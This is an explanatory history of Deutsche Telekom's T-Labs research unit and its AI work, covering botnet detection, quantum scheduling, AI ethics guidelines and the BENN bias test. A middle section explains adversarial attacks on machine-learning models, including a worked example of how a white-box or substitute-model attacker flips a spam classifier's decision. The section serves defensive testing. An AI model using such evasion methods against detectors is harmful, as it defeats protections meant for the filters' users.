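# Telekom Innovation Laboratories (T-Labs) and Deutsche Telekom's in-house AI research

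## Founding and university partnerships, 2004 to 2016

T-Labs is the research and development unit of Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telephone and internet company. Deutsche Telekom founded it in Berlin in April 2004 together with Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin). TU Berlin (2004) announced it as the "Deutsche Telekom Innovation Center". It opened as Deutsche Telekom Laboratories, later became Telekom Innovation Laboratories, and now goes by T-Labs. Its researchers have worked on networks, security, user interfaces and media services, and AI did not become a core area until 2017. Deutsche Telekom's *20 years of T-Labs* credits the unit with 1,600 patents, about a third of those the company holds, and more than 3,000 publications. Over those two decades, the laboratory grew to over 300 people and then shrank. T-Labs now gives its size as a little over 40.

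### Why a telephone company wanted a university

Before 2004 Deutsche Telekom had cut its research and development back almost entirely to development. This made some sense for a network operator, since equipment makers drive most of the technical progress and operators buy the result. But Rohrbeck and Arnold (2006), in *Making university-industry collaboration work*, argue that a company in that position can misjudge how new its own ideas are, because it sees too little of what happens elsewhere. They interviewed four managers about why the laboratory was founded and ranked the reasons. Access to outside ideas and the newest university research came first. Recruiting and a steady renewal of know-how ranked high, sharing the risk of basic research came in the middle, and saving money hardly counted.

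Rohrbeck and Arnold both worked for the laboratory, and they judged it a success when it was about a year and a half old. Their ranking is good evidence of the managers' goals but much weaker evidence that the laboratory met them.

The university partnerships also had a commercial motive. Arnold and Freese (2007) noted in *Deutsche Telekom Laboratories* that the German patent office grants more than 15,000 patents a year and that only about half are ever used. They expected long university partnerships to improve that rate, which short research contracts had failed to do.

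### How the affiliated institute works

T-Labs was legally an affiliated institute (*An-Institut*) of TU Berlin and also an operating unit of Deutsche Telekom's headquarters. An affiliated institute is a privately organised institute that has ties to a university's teaching and research but is not part of the university. Under the rules of another Berlin university (Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, 2012), the academic senate grants this status on a proposal from the faculties that work with the institute, and a contract settles the details. Deutsche Telekom supplied T-Labs with money, management and links to customers, while TU Berlin supplied the chairs, a place in the curriculum and a scientific community that young researchers wanted to join.

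This double status mattered most for hiring. At the official opening in April 2005, which Chancellor Gerhard Schröder attended, Deutsche Telekom explained that the laboratory could employ professors because it was an institute under private law. The plan at that point was for 75 posts, 25 for Telekom employees and 50 for international researchers. Rohrbeck and Arnold report that the laboratory hired only people with doctorates as academic staff, because it expected researchers at that stage to be curious about industry and used to short contracts. By 2010, the laboratory was using more than ten types of employment contract, according to Arnold, Erner and colleagues in *Applied Technology and Innovation Management*.

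Telekom also paid for endowed chairs, which are university professorships funded by an outside sponsor, at least at first. In 2001, before the laboratory existed, it endowed a chair at TU Berlin for "Intelligent Networks and Management of Distributed Systems", which went to the computer scientist Kurt Geihs. Telekom covered all staff and running costs for five years, 3.6 million marks, and added 1.5 million marks for equipment, for a total of about 2.6 million euros (TU Berlin, 2001). Kurt Kutzler, then a vice-president of the university, welcomed the money as help at a time of tight budgets.

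Both Telekom and the scientists influenced the choice of research topics. The laboratory consisted of Strategic Research, which housed the professors and their postdoctoral researchers, and Innovation Development, where Telekom staff worked on projects that a business unit could take over within about three years. According to Arnold and Freese, the scientists in Strategic Research faced no restriction in their choice of subject. But Telekom had named the field of each chair before anyone held it, and Rohrbeck and Arnold describe agreed deliverables and performance indicators for both parts of the laboratory. Researchers could also earn a bonus by advising an Innovation Development project. The scientists therefore had real freedom within limits set by Telekom, which is probably the most that a company laboratory can offer.

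Because universities need to publish and companies prefer to keep results private, the laboratory limited how long Telekom could take to claim a discovery. The company had first refusal on the rights and several weeks to decide whether it wanted them.

Peter Möckel, a Telekom strategy expert, ran the laboratory from its early days, and Bernd Girod of Stanford University was responsible for scientific quality. The steering committee included Sahin Albayrak, whose DAI-Labor at TU Berlin works on software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. DAI-Labor's *Foundation of Telekom Laboratories (T-Labs)* credits Albayrak with a major role in setting up the laboratory. By the end of the decade, Möckel reported directly to the company's chief product and innovation officer, and academics made up half of the unit.

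### The Berlin chairs

Telekom promised four endowed chairs at TU Berlin by the end of 2005, for security, usability, intelligent networks and media technology. The plan mentioned AI only as one part of future user interfaces, alongside voice control and gesture recognition. The chairs came later than promised and differed somewhat from the plan. By 2007, media technology was no longer on the list of research fields, and service-oriented network operation had become a separate field.

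Anja Feldmann arrived in 2006, after several years at AT&T and a chair in Munich. She took over the title of the Geihs chair as its first five years of funding ran out. She measures internet traffic to learn where data flows, where it jams, and how a network should change as a result. She also worked on systems that defend fast networks against targeted attacks. In 2011 she won the Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award, and the laboratory soon listed it among its own successes. Leopoldina's *Professor Dr Anja Feldmann* dates the end of the Telekom endowment to 2013. The professorship continued at TU Berlin, as endowed chairs are meant to, under the new name of internet network architectures.

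Sebastian Möller's chair for quality and usability followed in 2007. Möller studies how people experience speech and multimedia services, and how to measure that experience well enough for engineers to act on it. His chair was the closest to the voice interfaces in the 2005 plan. Since 2009, Axel Küpper has held the chair for service-centric networking, which concerns the design of services that run across a network.

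The most important appointment for the later work on AI was that of Jean-Pierre Seifert, who has held the chair for security in telecommunications since 2008. His group attacks hardware that is supposed to be secure. TU Berlin's *Neue Einstein-Professur für Sicherheit in der Telekommunikation* (2019) summarizes the group's finding that almost all the hardware protection then on the market was inadequate, including products that guard state secrets. According to the same announcement, the university, T-Labs and the Einstein Foundation, a Berlin research funder, had pooled funds to keep Seifert in the city.

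There were also several smaller professorships. Alexander Raake worked on assessing internet-based applications, Tansu Alpcan on autonomous security, and Gesche Joost on interaction design. Joost was at the Berlin University of the Arts from 2010.

### Beersheba, Budapest and Vienna

Telekom's most productive security partnership was with Ben-Gurion University of the Negev (BGU) in Beersheba, Israel. The two were already running network-security projects together in 2005, and the company dates the formal collaboration from 2006. Within a year or so, a branch laboratory had opened there, Deutsche Telekom Laboratories at Ben-Gurion University, which worked on security and usability among other subjects. Yuval Elovici, a BGU professor, directed it.

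The branch worked on different terms from Berlin. Most of its staff were BGU teachers and students, who did research for Telekom and also published it as academic articles. The arrangement was closer to a standing research contract with one department than to a second institute. This makes it harder to tell which of the group's papers were Telekom work.

From 2016 T-Labs extended the chair model to two more countries. Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest set up a professorship in data science and engineering under Tomáš Horváth to extract economic and environmental information from mobile-network data. TU Wien in Vienna followed in 2017 with a professorship in data intelligence, held by Allan Hanbury. The two titles show that interest had moved from networks and their users, the subjects of the 2005 chairs, to the data that networks produce. T-Labs (2025) still counted both universities among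 its main partners, along with BGU.

### The turn towards products

The laboratory moved from research towards products under Heinrich Arnold, its head from 2011 to 2016. The shift is usually credited to his time as head, but it began earlier, and he contributed to it from the start as head of Innovation Development under Möckel. By 2007 that half of the laboratory had delivered BroadWave, a system that keeps a moving vehicle online by switching between available mobile, wireless and satellite links. Deutsche Bahn was using it in its high-speed trains. A first spin-off, Qiro, offered local search on mobile phones. Another project, Contigo, was an early recommendation system that automatically built profiles of films and programmes and matched them with a changing profile of each viewer's interests.

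Staff numbers show the shift towards industry. The 2005 plan called for two researchers for every Telekom employee, and about a hundred more Telekom experts joined in 2008. Slides by Telekom Innovation Laboratories (2013) list 180 Telekom experts and somewhat more than 150 researchers for 2011, so the industrial side had become the larger one early in Arnold's tenure. The slides also report six professorships at Berlin universities, 250 publications a year, a patent a week, and new ventures including the cloud-computing firm Zimory.

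Under Arnold, T-Labs focused on cloud computing, the connected home, mobile payment and joint projects with other industries, such as a 2012 project with the software company SAP to speed containers through the port of Hamburg. The laboratory reportedly produced about twenty spin-offs in those years, but this figure appears to come from people close to it and does not show how many of the companies lasted.

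### An early machine-learning case: the honeypot study

In January 2016 the Beersheba branch presented a study of botnets at Cybertech, a security conference in Tel Aviv. The study shows what the partnership could do with Telekom's data. A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge, to send spam or overwhelm websites. Each infected machine looks like a separate attacker, so it is hard to tell which machines belong to the same botnet.

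Telekom had suitable data from its honeypots, decoy computers that pose as worthwhile targets and log each attacker's internet address, location and behaviour. Ben-Gurion University's copy of an article from the news site Motherboard, *Botnets Plague the Web. This AI Is Out to Stop Them*, describes several hundred decoys, each attacked thousands of times a day for roughly a year. No analyst could read that much data, so the team, led by the BGU professors Bracha Shapira and Lior Rokach, used machine learning.

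A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer has worked out from examples, not only on handwritten rules. Training means adjusting those numbers until the model fits the examples. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result on.

The team used 17 algorithms to group machines that behaved alike, based on about 700 criteria such as how fast and for how many hours a machine sent messages. Ben-Gurion University (2016) announced that the grouping had exposed six botnets, and that the software could also distinguish human attackers from automated ones and predict future attacks.

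Two papers from the same year contain the part of the work that other researchers can examine. Bar, Shapira and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Attack Propagation Patterns in Honeypots Using Markov Chains Modeling*, analysed more than 167 million attacks on honeypots around the world. (Over a year, that would be about 1,500 a day for each of 300 decoys, so the figure fits the press account reasonably well.) Their tool, the Markov chain, is much simpler than a neural network. It treats an attack as a walk from one decoy to the next and assumes that the next step depends only on the present position. In the basic version, training is just counting. If *n(i, j)* is the number of times attackers went from decoy *i* directly to decoy *j*, the estimated probability of that step is

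*p(i, j) = n(i, j) / (sum of n(i, k) over all decoys k)*.

If attackers left decoy A 1,000 times and went to B on 300 of those occasions, the probability of moving from A to B is 0.3. Together, these steps form a network. Bar and colleagues found that some decoys were junctions through which many attacks spread, and that the routes differed with the country the attack came from. These findings help a security team decide where to put its decoys.

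Attackers' habits differ between countries, so a single chain for all attackers averages over habits that have little in common. In *Scalable attack propagation model and algorithms for honeypot systems*, Bar, Shapira and colleagues (2016) therefore trained several chains, for instance one per country, on about 170 million attacks. They added a test for novelty that multiplies the probabilities along an attacker's route. A very low result may indicate a new kind of attack. The chains can also generate artificial attack sequences for training. The methods worked on data sets of over a billion records.

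The finding of six botnets is harder to assess. The abstracts of the two papers cover the spread of attacks and do not mention six botnets, so the number depends on the announcement. The announcement gives no error rate and does not explain how the team confirmed that each group had a single master. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Researchers Discover Malicious Computer Code* (2016) also gives the count inconsistently, as both "approximately six" and "six distinct" botnets.

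The findings did not lead to arrests, although the first reports had suggested they might. At the time of the conference, Hayadan's *Networks of hostile software robots (botnets)* (2016) reported that police and intelligence agencies would soon receive the findings. Shortly afterwards, Telekom told Motherboard that it had no plans to share them because the data was too old to help trace the people controlling the botnets. The security expert Brian Krebs approved of the system but expected it to miss many botnets because they appear and disappear so quickly. The researchers hoped to run the algorithms on fresh data and detect a botnet while it was still spreading.

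## AI becomes a core research area, 2017 to 2019

The honeypot study applied machine learning to one security problem. In 2017, T-Labs made AI a research area in its own right, according to the re:publica conference's biography of Claudia Pohlink, the head of the T-Labs AI team. The laboratory now had three core fields, which Deutsche Telekom calls Decentralization, Intelligence and Experiences. Decentralization mostly meant blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep so that no single party controls it. Intelligence meant AI, and Experiences covered user interfaces, media and smart cities.

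Most of the Berlin chairs had covered a part of Telekom's business, such as security or network operations. AI and blockchain were general technologies, so the laboratory had to find out where the company could use them. In *Lieber künstlich intelligent als natürlich dumm*, a set of slides from the AI team, Fischer lists possible applications: network planning, maintenance, fraud detection, financial forecasts, television recommendations, churn models and virtual assistants for customer service. Fischer does not claim that T-Labs had built them all.

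The laboratory concentrated on prototypes, both proofs of concept (which show that an idea can work) and minimum viable products (first versions with just enough functions for a trial). This continued the turn towards products under Arnold and may help to explain why the AI team's early projects led to so few papers.

### Pohlink's team and its network projects

Claudia Pohlink came to T-Labs from Telekom's Chief Data Office. One of her projects there was Data Cockpit, a tool that lets customers see and control how the company uses their data. Fischer reports high acceptance among customers, but the finding comes from workshop sessions with 31 people in late 2016.

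In an interview in *A New Era in Tech for Business, Society* (von der Au, 2021), Pohlink said the team's work was to connect universities with business. Its members looked for academic ideas that companies would need in three to five years. Her example was zero-shot learning, in which a model recognises something that was not in its training data. A model trained on pictures of horses can identify a zebra if someone adds words such as "white" and "stripes".

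The team applied machine learning mainly to Telekom's own networks. One project concerned 5G mobile networks, which operators were then preparing to launch. Another concerned automated capacity planning for the core network, which connects the regional and radio networks with each other and with the internet. Planners have to estimate how much traffic each connection will carry and expand it before it becomes overloaded, but not so early that the equipment stands idle. Machine learning suits this task because models can be trained on past traffic data. Neither project seems to have led to a published result in those years, so it is unclear whether the forecasts were better than those of Telekom's planners.

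### PlanQK and the workshop problem

The German economics ministry funded PlanQK, short for "Platform and Ecosystem for Quantum-Assisted Artificial Intelligence", through a competition meant to bring AI out of the laboratory quickly, according to QAR-Lab's *PlanQK funded by BMWi in innovation competition*. T-Labs led Telekom's part, which IEEE ComSoc's *Deutsche Telekom’s T-Labs enters research partnership to progress quantum technologies* reported in January 2021. The consortium had 15 partners and 33 associated partners.

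T-Labs supplied problems from its own industry. In *Telekom focuses on research into quantum technologies*, Riepl names factory applications, optimising communication networks and grouping customers into segments. All three involve so many possible combinations that ordinary computers struggle with large problems. Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1 until someone reads them, and this could make them much faster for some problems.

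The project's most detailed public result from T-Labs is *Solving the Extended Job Shop Scheduling Problem with AGVs* (Geitz, Grozea and colleagues, 2021), which studies a workshop with four machines and one or more driverless vehicles that carry workpieces between them. Three of its five authors were from T-Labs and two from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. Each workpiece has to visit machines in a fixed order, a machine can handle only one piece at a time, and a vehicle needs time to drive to its next pick-up. The task is to finish everything as early as possible.

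They tried two methods. The first, constraint programming, searches through possible schedules on an ordinary computer and discards whole groups of them as soon as they break a rule. The second uses a quantum annealer, a machine that can only search for the combination of zeros and ones with the lowest cost. Geitz and colleagues therefore had to turn every rule into a cost. They gave each operation *i* one switch *x(i, t)* for each possible starting time *t*, with the value 1 if the operation starts then and 0 if it does not. The rule that every operation runs exactly once becomes the penalty

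*(x(i, 0) + x(i, 1) + ... + x(i, T − 1) − 1)²*,

where *T* is the number of time steps. If exactly one switch is on, the penalty is 0. If none or two are on, it is 1, and it rises further with every extra start. The complete model has nine kinds of penalty:

*total cost = α × (sum of the penalties) + finishing time*.

The factor *α* must be large enough that breaking a rule is never advantageous. The number of switches grows quickly. With 20 operations and 100 time steps, the problem already needs 2,000 switches, not counting those for the vehicles.

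Geitz and colleagues acknowledged the advantages of the ordinary method, constraint programming. It returns only schedules that obey all the rules, and with a complete search it can prove that a schedule is the best possible. An annealer only penalizes violations, so its answer may still contain some. Neither method learns from examples, so it is a stretch to call this work AI in the sense of the honeypot study.

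PlanQK did not bring quantum computing into Telekom's daily operations. Wieland (2021) counted five use cases that T-Labs was exploring, with D-Wave, Fujitsu and IBM among the hardware partners, but TelcoTitans' *T-Labs enters quantum realm for AI* judged it too soon for business cases. Pohlink expected the first practical uses within five years, mainly in chemistry, molecular biology and finance. The project made more progress on its other goal, a manufacturer-independent platform. Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems offers access to quantum app platform* announced that the company's IT services arm would sell access to it.

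T-Labs also worked with Telekom's network operations unit and Fujitsu on digital annealing, a stopgap that imitates a quantum annealer on conventional hardware. They wanted to spread data traffic evenly over the available lines. Bergmann's *What my godmother has to do with the Internet Turbo* illustrates the difficulty with a route of ten stops, which can run in 3.6 million different orders. The article, written for Telekom, presents digital annealing as a solution but gives no measurement of how much it improved the routing.

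### The nine guidelines of 2018

While the AI team was looking for applications, Manuela Mackert, Telekom's chief compliance officer, asked the units that built or used AI, including T-Labs, to develop an ethics policy for it. Deutsche Telekom's *We need a digital ethics policy* describes the resulting guidelines as binding on the whole company and among the first of their kind worldwide. In April 2018 Telekom presented them to an outside group that included a museum director, a teacher, a pupil and a federal minister. The preamble to the guidelines expressly excludes the effect of AI on jobs at Telekom.

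Deutsche Telekom's *Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI* contains nine commitments:

| Guideline | Commitment | Properties open to technical tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. We are responsible | Define who is responsible for each AI system | None |
| 2. We care | Obey the law and company values, and meet the same technical requirements as other IT systems | Robustness, security |
| 3. We put our customers first | Use AI and customer data where customers benefit | None |
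| 4. We are transparent | Tell customers when they are dealing with AI and how Telekom uses their data | None |
| 5. We are secure | Process personal data only with legal permission, and keep outsiders out | Privacy, security |
| 6. We set the grounds | Build systems that are auditable, fair and fully documented, and prevent "black boxes" | Fairness, explainability |
| 7. We keep control | Be able to stop any AI system, remove biased data and reset the system | Shutdown, bias |
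| 8. We foster the cooperative model | Combine the strengths of people and machines | None |
| 9. We share and enlighten | Spread knowledge about AI and its risks | None |

Guidelines 2, 5, 6 and 7 therefore depend on properties that engineers can test. In the introduction, Telekom also expects algorithms that interpret data or make decisions to be free of bias and "tested beforehand". But it did not specify a test, a pass mark or a definition of bias. A development team could commit to all nine guidelines in good faith and have no way to tell whether its model met them. Fischer drew the same conclusion in his slides, where he wrote, "We must turn our ethical ambitions into verifiable actions."

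### How adversarial attacks work

The AI team published its first substantial work on testing in October 2019, as a chapter in *Blick in die Blackbox* ("A look into the black box"), a volume on explainable AI from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. Horst Stein, Sebastian Fischer and Claudia Pohlink wrote the chapter, which covers adversarial attacks, deliberate changes to data that make a model give a wrong output. Adversarial attacks are relevant to explainability because someone who knows which features influence a model's output also knows where the model is vulnerable.

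In a digital attack, the attacker controls the data that enters the model. For example, a spammer might alter an image advertisement before uploading it so that the spam filter classifies it as harmless. In a physical attack, the attacker cannot access the camera or microphone that supplies the data, so they change what it records. Stein, Fischer and Pohlink cite an experiment in which researchers altered a stop sign in a way that resembled ordinary graffiti. People still saw a stop sign, but the image-recognition systems tested classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

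Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and all its internal numbers. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had this knowledge when they added faint noise to a recording of the first words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which a speech-recognition network then transcribed as the first words of *Pride and Prejudice*. A black-box attacker knows neither the design nor the numbers. (The "black box" in Telekom's guidelines is something else, a model whose results nobody can explain.)

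A very simple model is enough to show why small changes can do so much. Suppose that it has 100 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. A positive total means "harmless" and a negative one "spam". A certain message scores +0.3. A white-box attacker can read the sign of every weight, so they lower each input with a positive weight by 0.05 and raise each input with a negative weight by 0.05. Every one of these changes pushes the score down by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Together they move it by

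*100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5*,

from +0.3 to −0.2, and the decision flips. (A spammer would do the same in reverse.) Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.05. The danger also grows with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, a shift of slightly more than 0.0003 per input would flip a score of +0.3, and even a small photograph has more inputs than that.

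Neural networks are not linear, and Stein, Fischer and Pohlink note that researchers disagree about why these networks are so vulnerable. But an attacker with full access to a network can calculate how its output responds to a small change in each input and then proceed in much the same way.

Without that access, an attacker can query the model many times and train a substitute on its outputs. An attack on the substitute often works on the original too, which researchers call transfer. In the linear example, suppose the substitute has the right sign for only 90 of the 100 weights. Ninety changes then push the score down and ten push it up, for a net shift of 80 × 0.005 = 0.4. The score falls to −0.1, and the decision still flips. Keeping a model's internal numbers secret is therefore only a partial defence.

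The chapter acknowledges that there had been no major attack of this kind on an AI system in use, and that most of the known examples came from researchers. It predicts that this will change as AI spreads and published attacks become easier to copy. The risk was relevant to Telekom because spammers and botnet operators have a reason to attack the models that detect them. Pohlink also mentioned voice assistants, which an attacker might trigger with a disruptive noise.

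### Defences

The chapter's main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, label the altered examples correctly and add them to the training data. The linear model would have to learn weights that keep a harmless message's score above zero even after the worst possible shift. With the weights in the example, the message would need a score above 0.5 before the attack. Developers can produce the hostile examples with hand-written methods or a second neural network. The weakness of adversarial training is that it prepares a model best for attacks that resemble the ones in training.

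An extension, adversarial logit pairing, trains the model to give similar raw scores to the clean and altered versions of the same image. SafetyNet adds a detector that monitors the later layers of the network and rejects an input if the activity there looks suspicious. Other researchers had developed all three methods. T-Labs planned to contribute a way to find out how much a given model needed them and whether they helped.

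### The toolkit planned with Ben-Gurion University

T-Labs and security researchers at BGU were building a test environment for AI models. It was meant to measure how vulnerable a model is to attack, identify suitable countermeasures, and check for bias and leaks of private data.

A model can compromise privacy by revealing something about the people in its training data. Fischer gives the example of a model that predicts when hospital patients will go home. An attacker who already has some data about a person may be able to work out from its predictions that the person's records were used to train it, and hence that the person was once in hospital.

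Telekom had encountered bias in its own marketing. Pohlink told von der Au that a model at one of the company's national subsidiaries had left customers over 50 out of certain campaigns because it had learned that people of that age seldom change their contracts. She thought this view of 50-year-olds was outdated and the bias was bad for business. Testing for such bias requires a definition of fairness, and there is more than one. In their own chapter for Bitkom, Maike Havemann and Robin Rojowiec of IBM distinguish group fairness, which compares statistics such as approval rates between groups, from individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike.

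Stein, Fischer and Pohlink suggested two products based on the toolkit. One was a "virus scanner" for AI, which would check a live system for signs that attackers had compromised it. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, since an ordinary virus scanner can look for known malicious code, whereas an altered image may contain nothing suspicious in itself. The other was a self-service tool that would let developers test a model against minimum standards of robustness before launch. They would receive a binding report on the model's quality, which an official body would then confirm so that it could serve as legal proof.

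The toolkit was meant to back the guidelines with technical tests. A robustness test would check a model against guideline 2, a privacy test against guideline 5, and a bias test against the fairness requirements in guidelines 6 and 7. The pre-launch report would provide a checkable record that the model had been "tested beforehand". The idea was sound, but in 2019 it depended on unspecified standards and an unnamed official body. The same partnership later produced BENN, a bias test.

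### A thin record on explainability

The planned toolkit had no component for explainability, although guideline 6 rules out black boxes. T-Labs also did not write about explanation methods in the Bitkom volume. Andreas Dewes of the data-protection firm KIProtect described the best-known ones, including LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a single decision. For a network that tells apples from bananas, LIME might show that shape mattered more than colour. Authors from Fujitsu, IBM and two Fraunhofer institutes covered the applications. Detecon, Telekom's consulting subsidiary, contributed a chapter on why society needs AI systems to be transparent.

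T-Labs publications on explainability itself are also hard to find for later years. The closest is a doctoral thesis at BGU, *Trustworthy AI Through Cross-Disciplinary Assessment of Robustness, Bias, Explainability, and Privacy* (Giloni, 2025). Its title includes the three subjects of the 2019 toolkit as well as explainability, and one of its supervisors was Yuval Elovici, who had directed the Beersheba branch. But the university's catalogue entry lists no Telekom funding, so the thesis does not count as T-Labs research.

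In the current short version of its *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, Deutsche Telekom uses the word "explainable" for the ninth guideline, where it means sharing knowledge about AI with the public. A customer who wants to know why a model made a particular decision would have to rely on the sixth guideline, which the short version reduces to a promise to review and evaluate the data used in the company's AI.

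## Tests for bias and attacks, 2020 to 2025

T-Labs and BGU had planned to include a bias check in their toolkit, and they soon published one. *BENN* (Bias Estimation Using Deep Neural Network), by Giloni, Grolman and colleagues (2020), presents a method that scores how much each feature influences a model's predictions. Three of the seven authors, including Sebastian Fischer of the T-Labs AI team, listed Deutsche Telekom as an affiliation.

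Developers already had many measures of bias, but these can give conflicting results. Some compare how often men and women receive a favourable decision, and others compare how often the model is right about each group, so a model can pass one comparison and fail the other. Some give only a yes or a no, while others give a number on their own scale. Many also require the true outcome for each person, which a company may not have. Giloni and colleagues wanted a single score between 0 and 1 that would work for any model and that non-experts could interpret.

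### How BENN works

BENN can test, for example, a churn model, which predicts which customers are about to cancel their contract. It needs a sample of customer data and permission to query the model, but no knowledge of the model's design. A separate neural network, the generator, reads one customer's data and produces a number to add to each feature. BENN adds these numbers to the data and queries the churn model again. If the prediction changes a lot when the entry for gender changes, the model relies on gender.

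Training adjusts the generator until a quantity called the loss is as small as possible:

*L = −λ₁ × sum over i of (M(xᵢ + B(xᵢ)) − M(xᵢ))² + λ₂ × sum over i of (nᵢ)² + λ₃ × sum over i and j of (B(xᵢ) − B(xⱼ))²*

Here *xᵢ* is the data of customer *i*, *B(xᵢ)* is the proposed change, *M* is the prediction of the model under test, and *nᵢ* is the number of features that the generator alters for that customer. The term with *λ₁* measures how far the prediction moves and has a minus sign, so a bigger movement makes the loss smaller. The term with *λ₂* grows with every altered feature, which pushes the generator to leave unimportant features unchanged. The term with *λ₃* compares the changes for every pair of customers and grows when they differ, so that the result describes the model as a whole rather than one customer's case. The weights *λ* balance these aims, and after trying values from 0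 to 1, the team set all three to 1.

The score for a feature is the average size of its changes, ignoring their signs. Suppose, as an illustration, that the generator changes the entry for gender by 0.6, −0.5 and 0.5 for three customers. The score is

*(0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.53*.

An ordinary average would give 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, because the negative change would cancel most of a positive one, although all three changes count as evidence that the model responds to gender. Because the score ignores whether each change is positive or negative, it does not show whether the model favours men or women, which a marketing department would need to know. Giloni and colleagues give the example of a churn model that predicts women will stay, so the company offers better incentives to men.

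The term with *λ₃* also works poorly for features such as gender. If the data records men as 0 and women as 1, a test of gender should raise the value for men and lower it for women. But the term heavily penalizes changes in opposite directions. The squared difference between changes of 0.6 and −0.5 is 1.21, compared with 0.01 for changes of 0.6 and 0.5. If the generator avoids the penalty by adding 0.5 to everyone's value, a woman ends up with a gender value of 1.5, which no real customer has.

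Giloni and colleagues also do not explain how they dealt with a problem in the training. They used gradient descent, which improves a network by following how tiny changes affect the loss. But the number of altered features changes only in jumps, and so does the output of the decision trees that served as test models for the public data.

BENN rests on a principle called fairness through unawareness. Giloni and colleagues take this to mean that protected features, which are personal attributes such as gender, should have no effect on the prediction. The known difficulty is that other features can stand in for protected ones. A model that never receives a customer's gender may still treat women differently because of their occupation. Giloni and colleagues expect BENN to help because it scores all features at once. But someone still has to recognise that a high score for occupation may reflect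 gender, and that takes the kind of expert BENN was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the evaluation showed

The team tested BENN on three public data sets that researchers often use to study bias: COMPAS (defendants' risk of reoffending), Adult (income) and Statlog (credit in Germany). They added a small synthetic data set with one completely fair feature and one completely biased feature. The last test used a working churn model from a European telecom, with 95,704 samples and 28 features. For comparison, they converted 21 existing measures to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the highest result for each feature.

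| Data | Protected feature | Highest of 21 existing measures | BENN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Fair feature | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | Biased feature | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| COMPAS | Age | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Adult | Race | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Adult | Gender | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Statlog | Gender | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Churn model | Gender | 0.29 | 0.54 |

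Giloni and colleagues counted BENN as successful if it never scored below the highest existing measure, ranked the protected features of a data set in the same order, and exceeded the existing measure by about the same amount for each feature. BENN met all three criteria, apart from a shortfall of 0.005 on the synthetic biased feature.

These criteria are too easy to meet. A method that gave every feature a score of 1 would never fall below the existing measures. The baseline was also already severe, because it was the highest of 21 results. For the churn model, BENN may have found bias that all the other measures understated, or it may exaggerate bias. The experiment cannot show which, because nobody knew the true amount of bias. The criteria on ranking and on equal gaps test nothing for the churn model and Statlog, which each have only one protected feature, as the team acknowledges. A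 random order would match the baseline half the time for Adult and one time in six for COMPAS.

The scores are also hard to compare between models, although allowing such comparisons was one of the reasons for having a common scale. BENN gives similar scores to gender in Statlog (0.53) and race in Adult (0.60), while the existing measures give 0.22 and 0.53. These scores therefore could not support a single pass mark for all models, which the minimum standards in the 2019 plan would have required.

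In a more encouraging experiment, the team rebalanced the data to reduce bias and repeated the measurements. BENN's score always moved in the same direction as the highest score among the existing measures. This suggests that BENN is more useful for checking whether an attempt to reduce bias has helped than for grading a model.

Giloni and colleagues concede that users cannot see how BENN arrives at its scores, and that simpler statistics are easier to explain. A manager could understand a finding that 30% of men and 20% of women received an offer, and check it by hand, but could do neither with a score of 0.54 from a neural network. This opacity is awkward for Deutsche Telekom, whose guidelines rule out black boxes. The team left an explanation mechanism, and an extension to images and other unstructured data, for future work.

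### Magenta Austria

Giloni and colleagues do not name the telecom that owned the churn model. It was probably a Telekom company, since an operator would hardly give real customer data to a competitor's researchers. Telekom's subsidiary Magenta Austria is a plausible candidate. Deutsche Telekom's *Bias and fairness in AI* (2022) describes how T-Labs worked with Magenta on its churn models and its propensity models, which estimate how likely a customer is to do something such as buy a product. The aim was to make sure the models did not systematically neglect certain groups.

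The company's note dates from January 2022 and does not mention BENN. It describes an evaluation of "common bias measurements" and matching countermeasures, which would fit the 21 existing measures at least as well as BENN. It gives no results, so it is unclear which groups, if any, the models had neglected and whether Magenta changed anything. Still, the project shows that T-Labs took bias testing beyond public data sets to a business that used such models.

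### The ethics rules and the Digital Ethics Assessment

Telekom's 2021 professional-ethics guide, *KI-Engineering und -Nutzung* ("AI engineering and use"), gives employees methods and tips for applying the company's 2018 guidelines during development. One goal is for a specific person to be responsible for the legal compliance of every part of an AI system.

The Digital Ethics Assessment is an internal review of products and services that contain AI. Deutsche Telekom's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2022), a report on the company's voluntary digital commitments, lists both the guide and the assessment as implemented. Telekom added the assessment to its existing Privacy and Security Assessment. In that process, experts advise on the most critical and complex projects and must approve them before they go into operation. The ethics part covers documentation, responsibilities and the avoidance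 of discrimination.

There is no sign that Telekom made BENN or any other specific bias test part of such a review, though one would fit well. The steps against bias in the 2022 report are training, guidance and review, plus an outside audit of chatbots for business customers. Deutsche Telekom's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2023) adds a digital ethics team, founded in the legal department in 2022, and cites trained data specialists and quality assurance in place of the chatbot audit. Neither account of these steps names a bias measure or a threshold. Individual teams may well have used such tests, and the guide may recommend them, but Telekom does not present them as a condition for approval.

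The chatbot audit was the closest Telekom came to the officially recognised standard that the toolkit plan had called for. It used AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services from the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. The criteria include freedom from bias, transparency, resilience and data quality. Telekom reports that it was the first company in Germany to have an AI cloud service checked against these criteria.

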